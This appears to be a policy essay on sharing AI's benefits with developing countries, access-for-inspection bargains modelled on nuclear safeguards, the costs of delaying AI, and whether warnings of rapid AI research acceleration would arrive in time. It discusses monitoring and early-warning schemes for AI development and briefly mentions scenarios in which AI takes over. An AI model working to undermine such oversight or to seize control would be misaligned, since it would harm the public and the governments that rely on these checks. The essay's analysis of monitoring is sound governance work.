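Use of AI is more widespread than ownership, with over a billion people using conversational AI every week, but the UN panel finds that adoption in the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America lags far behind. AI companies do not publish comparable figures, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A quarter of the world's people are offline and cannot use a chatbot. Language is another barrier, because developers build and test AI in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages.

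Expertise is scarce too. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main talks on governing AI. The Geneva meeting has since included most of them, but it lasted only two days.

### What developing countries asked for in Geneva

Uruguay spoke in Geneva for China and the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and distinguished access to the technology from the capacity to shape it. The group asked for lasting help with building universities, regulators and research centres, voluntary funding, and future dialogues that lead to actual projects.

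South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling for mandatory technology transfer. It also wants countries to treat the data that trains AI as a national resource and to control how others use it. Mwebantu's *Global AI governance* (2026) reports that Senegal's digital minister, Samba Diouf, wanted developing countries to help design AI as well as use it. Kenya has asked for developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers", according to The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*.

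The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Brookings notes that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Persuading most of the world's governments to join a monitoring scheme will probably require offering them help with capacity-building as well as warnings about risks.

There is also a safety argument for access. The UN panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer means to withstand and repair the damage. If criminals use a new model to find flaws in hospital software, a hospital in Nairobi needs a model at least as good to find them first. An alert alone would warn the hospital's staff of the danger but would not give them the means to find the flaws.

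The sums under discussion are small compared with what the industry spends. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* reports that the UN secretary-general has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. The UN panel uses a projection that five American technology companies will invest about $770 billion in 2026, which is about $3 billion every day and a half.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

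China has offered developing countries an organisation of their own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the global South.

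Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* interprets the objection as a rebuke to the United States. It also says that none of the 29 countries belonged to the G7 or the EU, and that Western observers tend to see the organisation as being for show.

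WAICO has since grown but is not yet fully established. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists 26 November as the agreement's effective date, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it is unclear whether the treaty itself is in force. China will run the organisation in the meantime, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

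Klerk.ru lists WAICO's tasks as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. The list does not include warnings or inspections.

The United States has its own offer. In June it signed a statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries, and Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for chips and minerals, grew to 24 signatories. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Joining both is sensible for a smaller country, which can get better terms when two powers compete for it. But that competition makes the powers less likely to insist on strict safety conditions.

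### Ways to share the benefits

| What a country receives | What it can do | Which risks spread |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to a foreign model | Use AI at once, without its own chips | Misuse, which the supplier can still watch for and stop; dependence on the supplier |
| Open weights | Adapt a model, keep data at home and never lose access | Misuse that nobody can monitor or reverse |
| Compute | Train and adapt its own models | More places where somebody could build a dangerous model |
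| Training and institutions | Choose, test and regulate AI | Few, though some skills also help attackers |
| A share of revenue | Spend the money as it likes | No technical risk, but a financial interest in faster AI development |

Online access is the quickest kind to provide and the easiest to withdraw. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that subsidising it brings more researchers into AI but deepens their dependence on the supplier, so the paper favours open weights and regional computing centres. The export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic's models in 2026 support this view, because they showed that a supplier's government can interfere with access even when the company wants to sell.

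Compute gives a country more independence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres that are required to serve developing countries and partly financed by donors and development banks. Contracts would protect users' data and let them move their work elsewhere. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in October the UN Development Programme and GSMA, the mobile operators' association, agreed to improve access to compute in Africa. Shared centres also suit people who want limits on AI, since inspectors can watch one large site more easily than a hundred small ones. However, the country that hosts the centre would still have power over the others.

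Training and institutions take longest to develop but often decide whether the rest is useful. The UN panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students using a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, while the guided version largely avoided this harm. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat those identified.

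Revenue sharing is the least developed option. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from researchers at Oxford, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a significant fraction of world output. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a precedent between states. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore owes 1% of their value from the sixth year, rising to 7% by the twelfth, and the treaty's members share the money. The United States has never joined. In July the UN panel put the combined revenue of five AI companies at $73 billion a year. A 1% share would bring in $730 million, about a quarter of Guterres's fund.

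### Access in exchange for inspection

Governments have traded access for inspection before. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that nuclear powers should deposit some of their material with an international agency, which would guard it and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. This plan, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. But suppliers preferred to deal directly with countries they favoured, and the agency had no fuel reserve of its own until 2019.

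Some of that help came without adequate checks. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but no international inspectors verified that it did. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set out a clearer bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed its members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

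After India's test, the main suppliers agreed to restrict exports of equipment that could produce bomb material. Many developing countries complained that they had accepted inspection and were now losing the access they had been promised. The suppliers had a rule against trading with countries that do not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, but in 2008 they exempted India, which had never signed the treaty. Countries considering a similar deal on AI could fairly ask whether suppliers would keep their side of it.

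### What an AI bargain would offer

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies jointly buy a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. Users in member countries would get online access to the model from the partnership or from licensed national organisations that adapted it to local needs.

Under a wider bargain, a developing country might get guaranteed access to a leading model, time at a regional computing centre and help repairing its hospitals' software. In return, it would register its large clusters, admit inspectors, report AI incidents and stay below an agreed limit on training. This would be easier to enforce than a nuclear bargain, because a supplier can cut off online access in minutes if a country breaks the rules, whereas Canada could not take back a working reactor. Recipients would worry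 about this power, so an international body would need to decide when a supplier may use it.

Most developing countries would have little to inspect, which weakens their bargaining position. A government's promise not to train a frontier model is worth little if it could not afford to train one, so these countries would need something else to trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points to the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries provide genetic resources in return for a share of the benefits. For AI, the equivalent might be health data, minerals, cheap electricity or sites for data centres. Governments cannot bargain with data that companies take for free, which helps explain why the South Centre wants them to control national data.

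Supplier states could have several reasons to refuse. More users would mean more chances to steal or misuse a model, and companies may not want to give away what they could sell. A fair bargain would also require suppliers to accept inspection themselves, which the current US government is unlikely to do. As long as the United States and China compete for partners, each can win them more easily by offering access without conditions.

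The nuclear bargain also relied on a technical distinction that AI lacks. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, so a supplier can provide fuel without providing a weapon. An AI model that finds flaws in hospital software can help an attacker as well as the hospital.

### What a year's delay costs

Supporters of access often oppose slowing AI down, because patients and farmers in poor countries would wait longer for its benefits. A delay might still be worthwhile if it reduces risk enough. If a year's delay forfeits 1% of everything at stake, for example, it must lower the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Lowering that chance from 10% to 8% would save 2% of what is at stake on average, but lowering it only to 9.5% would save 0.5%, which is less than the delay forfeits.

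The exact threshold is slightly lower, because a delay makes no difference if everything is lost anyway. If *p* is the original risk and *c* is the fraction of value lost to delay, the risk must fall by more than *c*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) for delay to be worthwhile. With a 10% risk and a 1% loss from delay, that is 0.91 percentage points.

The 1% figure is debatable. A year is 2.5% of the future for a person with 40 years to live, but only 0.01% for a civilisation that might last 10,000 years. Someone who counts future generations will therefore accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk than someone who counts only people alive today.

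*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, asks how long people should keep using AI if it raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In his model, they should continue while the growth rate exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. They should stop when it reaches 10, because 1% times 10 equals the 10% growth rate.

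How long people would choose to continue with AI despite the risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. On one common assumption (logarithmic utility), they continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If money loses its appeal faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they stop after about four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted about a 4% chance of extinction. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because they are then trading one risk of death for another.

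Applying the first assumption to someone with a tenth of the starting consumption gives 63 years instead of 40. The poor have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk for it. This strongly supports the access-first position, provided that the growth reaches them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is gloomier. It assumes that people who keep control of AI will also slow the economy, so growth accelerates massively only if AI takes over. In that case, a careful society would lose less by waiting.

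In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people now alive. Because they will all die without great medical advances, he thinks even a high risk is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

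A pause can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of taking the next step in development from the danger of existing systems, which continues during a pause. Waiting is worthwhile if the safety research done in that time removes more risk from later development than existing systems add. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of decisions about open weights, similarly counts harm before a release as well as after it.

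### Delay after a warning

Governments could choose to delay a new AI system only when they have a reason to. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new system is dangerous. If it is, there is a 30% chance of losing everything, and a year's delay would cut that to 15%. The figures below are averages, given as percentages of the value at stake.

| Policy | Saved | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
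| Always delay | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Delay after a perfect warning | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Delay after a warning that misses 4 in 10 dangers | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Delay after a warning that misses 7 in 10 dangers | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Delay after a warning that misses 4 in 10 and comes late, so that delay does half as much good | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The last three rows are based on a false alarm for one in ten safe systems. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 would be dangerous, and the better of the two imperfect warnings would catch 60 of them. It would also go off for 90 of the 900 safe ones, so only 40% of its alarms would be real. Following it would still be better than delaying every system, because governments would delay 150 systems instead of 1,000.

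With these numbers, always delaying is the better policy if the warning misses more than about 58% of dangers or arrives too late for a delay to do much good. The access-first position therefore depends heavily on monitoring. A country that wants AI's benefits soon should want reliable warnings, because without them a cautious world would delay everything. Nobody knows how many dangers a warning system for AI would miss.

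### Who gains, who loses and who decides

The average effect of a delay doesn't show how much its harms vary from one party to another. A patient with a fatal disease could die during a year's delay, while a company might lose a year's profit. People also benefit differently from lower risk, since a healthy child has many more years of life to protect than the patient does.

The calculation is also different for a country without access. Suppose that, relative to what it has at stake, such a country gains only a tenth as much from AI as the leading countries do, but a catastrophe would hurt it just as badly. It would then lose 0.1% of what it has at stake from a year's delay, so it should favour the delay if that reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Exclusion therefore gives a country good reason to want AI slowed. Sharing the benefits might persuade it to join a monitoring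 scheme, but would also give it a reason to oppose delays.

If a delay would make the world as a whole better off, those who gain could compensate those who lose. Rich countries could, for example, pay for more clinics and existing medicines in the countries that would wait longest for new ones. Without such compensation, a government in a poor country would have reason to suspect that its people were giving up benefits to make others safer.

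Disagreement about the probabilities is harder to resolve. Suppose seven of ten experts think a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the other three think it would lower it by 5 points. The average is 1.57 points, which justifies the delay if the loss from waiting is 1%, but the experts would vote against it by seven to three. Governments would have to agree on how to combine the estimates before seeing them, because afterwards each would prefer the method that gave the answer it wanted.

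A delay could even raise the risk, if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. If a delay has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by 1.5 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by 2, the average reduction is 0.8 points, too little to justify a 1% loss. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore explain how people would use the time. A 1% loss is much easier to justify for a year spent repairing hospital software and testing the new model than for a year of waiting.

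## Can a breakthrough be recognised early enough to act?

Delaying AI only after a warning gives up much less than always delaying it, but it works only if officials get warning of most dangers in time. Whether that is possible depends on how an advance comes about. Officials can extrapolate a steady trend from years of earlier results. They have much less evidence when a capability jumps suddenly, and they may not hear of an advance for months if a company makes it in private.

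### Steady trends

AI models usually master a hard test soon after researchers publish it. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and FrontierMath has followed this pattern. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores do not continue the old test's trend line, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

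METR's time horizon avoids this problem. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps of software work that take a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, so it could plot six years of models on one graph. It first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, but *METR Time Horizons* reports much faster growth since 2024 in its revised figures. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months. If that continues, by mid-2028 models could complete projects that take an expert several months.

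Even when a trend is regular, planners who get its speed wrong can misjudge where it will lead. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives 11-fold growth, while doubling every three months gives 256-fold growth.

AI performance is hardest to measure on the longest tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The upper end of the first estimate was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from too little data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a test cannot measure the upper limit of a model that completes nearly all of the test's longest tasks.

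The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, though its author had expected a factor of four. On ordinary work inside AI companies, time horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. A model that scored 12 hours on METR's tasks might therefore manage six working weeks on easy-to-check software tasks and half a day on ordinary company work. A minister who heard only one of these figures could easily be too alarmed or too reassured.

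### Sudden jumps

Some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 97% per step it succeeds in 54% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Testers who recorded only completed attacks would see a sudden jump that they could have anticipated by scoring each step.

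Other jumps are real, but it can take months to learn what they mean. When Anthropic's Mythos model showed much stronger hacking skills in spring 2026, some people took it as the start of a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged it too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained the jump. That was a reasonable judgement, but a faster trend and a one-off jump look the same until more models arrive, and by then the first model may have been in use for months.

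A new training method is even harder to anticipate, because nobody has scored its steps. Monitoring can help people notice a jump from such a method sooner, but probably cannot help them predict it.

### Advances hidden inside companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much outsiders can miss. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw results from unreleased models, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

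The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from a jump at Mythos. The case for a faster trend strengthened once METR included the internal models. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

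The estimate reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main index gave 1.9, but other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

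Readers also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining the speed-up would give other developers a road map. He is probably right, but a government evaluator with legal access could see the evidence without publishing it.

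Anthropic had also set itself an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

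METR had already argued, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Outsiders can evidently recognise a hidden advance within a few months if a company gives them access. Without that access, they would have had to rely on the August report.

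### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would master tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the superforecasters gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching the score it achieved by mid-2025, and the experts gave it about 21%.

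Surveys about more distant events are less stable, and their forecasts can't yet be checked for accuracy. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has made some of the boldest and most specific predictions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group moved its forecasts later that December, and Kokotajlo named a date around 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run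 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. That average made the scenario look more accurate than it was, since much of it came from test scores and data centre construction. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's help with research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

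METR's report changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) much more. On 10 November, they calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough at research in 2027 for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff.

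This forecast deserves attention, but it does not independently confirm METR's finding, because METR's report was the largest single influence on it. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Within months, its estimate of AI's help to research rose from a small fraction of the scenario's prediction to well above it. Either that help grew very fast or at least one of the measurements was poor, and probably both. A government that had planned around the group's central date would have had to rewrite its plan three times in a year.

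### The returns to research effort

A company can double its pace without starting an intelligence explosion. Much depends on the returns to research effort, which economists call *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the effective number of researchers. Chan and colleagues write the growth rate of software quality, *A*, as

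growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β), with *r* = λ/β

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress more researchers produce, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays the same. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

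The table takes β as 1 and starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use.

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 36 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if research were fully automated and nothing else limited it, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

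The estimates could also be wrong in ways those ranges do not capture. They come from years when companies were adding compute rapidly, so they may credit researchers with progress that depended on more chips, which would make *r* too high. But they leave out most improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, which would make *r* too low.

### What could hold progress back

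A high *r* does not help if compute, data or human labour runs short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training data for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but advances in biology may depend on slow laboratory work.

Time is another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies how long one generation of AI takes to produce the next. If each generation takes three months, there can be only four a year, however large each improvement is. In the most extreme models, capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, which Ord shows can happen only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. This is only partly reassuring, because growth can be faster than exponential without reaching that extreme.

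*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether AI's contribution to AI research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no increase in human staff or training compute. By the paper's rough calculation, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, 9% gives a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, compared with a fourfold gain at 15%.

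Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger. They published seven weeks before METR's report, and Cunningham works at METR. The two findings are compatible, since AI can double a company's pace while compute and staff keep growing, and the pace can then level off because the feedback is too weak to raise it further.

### What the start would look like

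As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a precise definition of when an intelligence explosion begins. At *r* = 1.4, the second doubling takes 3.4 months instead of 4.5, a difference that would probably look like ordinary good progress. The clearest sign would be several doublings in a row, each shorter than the last, at a company whose compute and staff were growing no faster than before.

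At the same time, AI would take over more of the research, and unreleased models would pull further ahead of public ones. People would become the slowest part of the process. This has already started at Anthropic, where sessions with its model are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a human to respond, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

With about a year of results since October 2025, METR could still only narrow the acceleration on its main index to between 1.5 and 2.8. At *r* = 1.4, a 32-fold gain takes 14 months, so an observer who waited for a year of data would have only about two months left to act on it.

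### How much time a warning leaves

Suppose officials see a clear signal today and take a year to write a rule and bring it into force. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year, so the rule will apply to systems eight times as capable as those that prompted it. With a doubling time of seven months, the increase is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took three quarters as long as the last, the increase would be more than 16-fold.

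Officials can allow for this by setting the trigger below the level they fear. Suppose they want safeguards in force before models can complete projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. The table shows the time horizon at which they would have to start.

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the time horizon doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
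| 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 months | 113 hours | 131 hours |

A government that needs a year to prepare has to act when models can do only two or three days' work, and many people will reasonably say then that the danger is remote. A government that has already written its rules and trained its inspectors can wait for much stronger evidence. It also has less need to know the true doubling time, because the two triggers in the last row of the table are close together.

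### How many alarms would be true

Suppose that there is a 5% chance each year of a dangerous advance, and that an alarm catches 80% of such advances but also goes off in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 years there would be 50 dangerous advances, and the alarm would catch 40. It would also go off in 95 of the 950 safe years. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, would be true.

The alarm system is still useful. An alarm raises the estimated chance of danger from 5% to 30%, and a year without one lowers it to about 1%. But a government that shut down a company at every alarm would be wrong seven times out of ten and would soon lose public support for the system.

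How far an alarm should persuade someone depends on how likely they already thought a breakthrough was. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a breakthrough at 20% should expect about two alarms in three to be true, while someone who puts it at 1% should expect only about one in 13. Two governments can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about what to do. Better tests would narrow the relative gap. If false alarms fell from 10% to 2%, the person who started at 1% should expect nearly three alarms in ten to be true.

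### Responses agreed in advance

A second test can help decide which alarms deserve a major response. If an independent team repeats the check with the same accuracy, it will confirm 32 of the 40 true alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones. About 77% of the confirmed alarms would then be true, but only 32 of the original 50 dangers would be flagged by both tests. The second team must use different questions and methods, because a shared flaw would produce the same mistake twice.

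The response can become stricter as the evidence gets stronger. After a first alarm, the company could tell officials in confidence, stop giving the model new permissions and move it to a network with no outside connection while another team repeats the tests. These steps do little harm if the alarm is false. If the second team confirms the danger, officials could pause the specific research involved, an option that Chan and colleagues want governments to develop with companies and data centre operators. A pause could expire after a fixed period unless officials showed reason to renew it.

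Governments need to agree on these steps beforehand, because a company facing a costly pause will dispute the evidence and a rival will demand to know why it should pause too. The agreement must also specify who makes the decision if the evidence is unclear. For example, an estimate of 1.9 with a range from 1.5 to 2.8 does not show whether a company has passed a threshold of 2. A workable rule might be to treat the threshold as crossed once an outside evaluator thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that it has been.

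Some policies can wait until a breakthrough's effects are visible. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments base security measures on what AI can do, but base help for workers on observed changes in the labour market. Retraining programmes can start after layoffs begin, but a power grid needs protection before an attack.

### Waiting for an accident

Some people who doubt that politicians will act on test results hope that a visible accident will persuade them. The Chernobyl disaster supports this hope. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. But the harm was obvious, crossed borders and had a known source. The IAEA also already existed and had published guidelines on such notifications in 1985.

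AI accidents may be less clear. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which did limited damage. In the following months, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, and the United States and China promised to set up an alert channel. Neither the accord nor the promised channel limits what a company may build. This is some evidence that an accident can prompt action, but not that the action will be strong enough to stop a worse accident.

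A series of small accidents could make people less alarmed, because accidents would come to seem normal. Companies can blame each one on a faulty model or a careless team. Once hospitals and banks depend on a system, switching it off becomes expensive, so its users will prefer to patch it. An event that reveals a technology's power may also encourage a race to develop it. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by expanding its own missile and space programmes.

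The larger problem is that nobody can choose how much harm the first serious accident will do. Governments should have draft rules and an investigating body ready so that they can learn from it and act quickly, but relying on an accident to prompt action means accepting harm that might have been prevented earlier.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A controlled trial could show how much AI helps researchers. METR's study in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. In an update, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. The study may also have missed the developers and tasks that would have gained most. An AI company could avoid this by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without its newest model.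 According to The Decoder, METR thinks such a trial would be hard to organise but extremely informative.

A trial would not show whether the gains compound. To judge that, outsiders need to know how fast training methods are improving inside companies, along with the spending and automation figures that a reporting law could require. If AI's share of research at Anthropic rose from 26% to 60% and progress stayed at about twice its old pace, something would clearly be holding progress back. If doubling times kept getting shorter while compute grew no faster than before, *r* would probably be above 1. Either result would be more convincing if it appeared at several companies.

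Forecasters can help by attaching dates to their predictions. The AI Futures Project has done so, and by the end of 2027 everyone will know whether a company would rather keep its AI than its human researchers. People who expect slower progress should be just as precise about what would change their minds.

Researchers could also test a proposed trigger by applying it to the results available at each point since 2023, including companies' internal results, and counting how often it would have gone off too late or for no reason. That period includes too few real breakthroughs to give exact rates, but even rough estimates would be better than the invented 80% and 10%.

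## Will rival states share warnings and keep agreements?

A government gives up little by sharing a warning, but an agreement to slow AI down would require it to give up something valuable every day, perhaps for years, and trust that its rival was doing the same. The United States and China matter most here because they lead in AI.

### Six obstacles

The advantage of being first is the most familiar obstacle. If a new model could find flaws in a rival's air defence software, the country that had it would be at its strongest in the weeks before the rival fixed them. Fear is also an obstacle, because a government that expects its rival to race regardless will race too, even if it would prefer that nobody did. Scher and colleagues think AI companies are in the same position, and note that Elon Musk has indicated he builds advanced AI because others would do it without him.

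Even a friendly warning can require a state to reveal secrets. Suppose American officials learn that a new model can break into a common type of power grid controller. To warn China, they would have to reveal that the flaw exists and that an American company has a model that can find it. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use. Chinese developers would also learn from the warning that the ability is achievable, which would help them decide whether to spend a billion dollars pursuing it.

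Inspection looks like espionage because inspectors who confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model also learn where it is and what it does. Barnett points out that this is a problem even for a country with no secret AI programme, because its rivals will want to look inside its military sites before they believe it has none. He suggests that, as a last resort, owners could disconnect their chips and let inspectors check that the chips have no power. That would reveal very little, but the owners would earn nothing from the chips while they were off.

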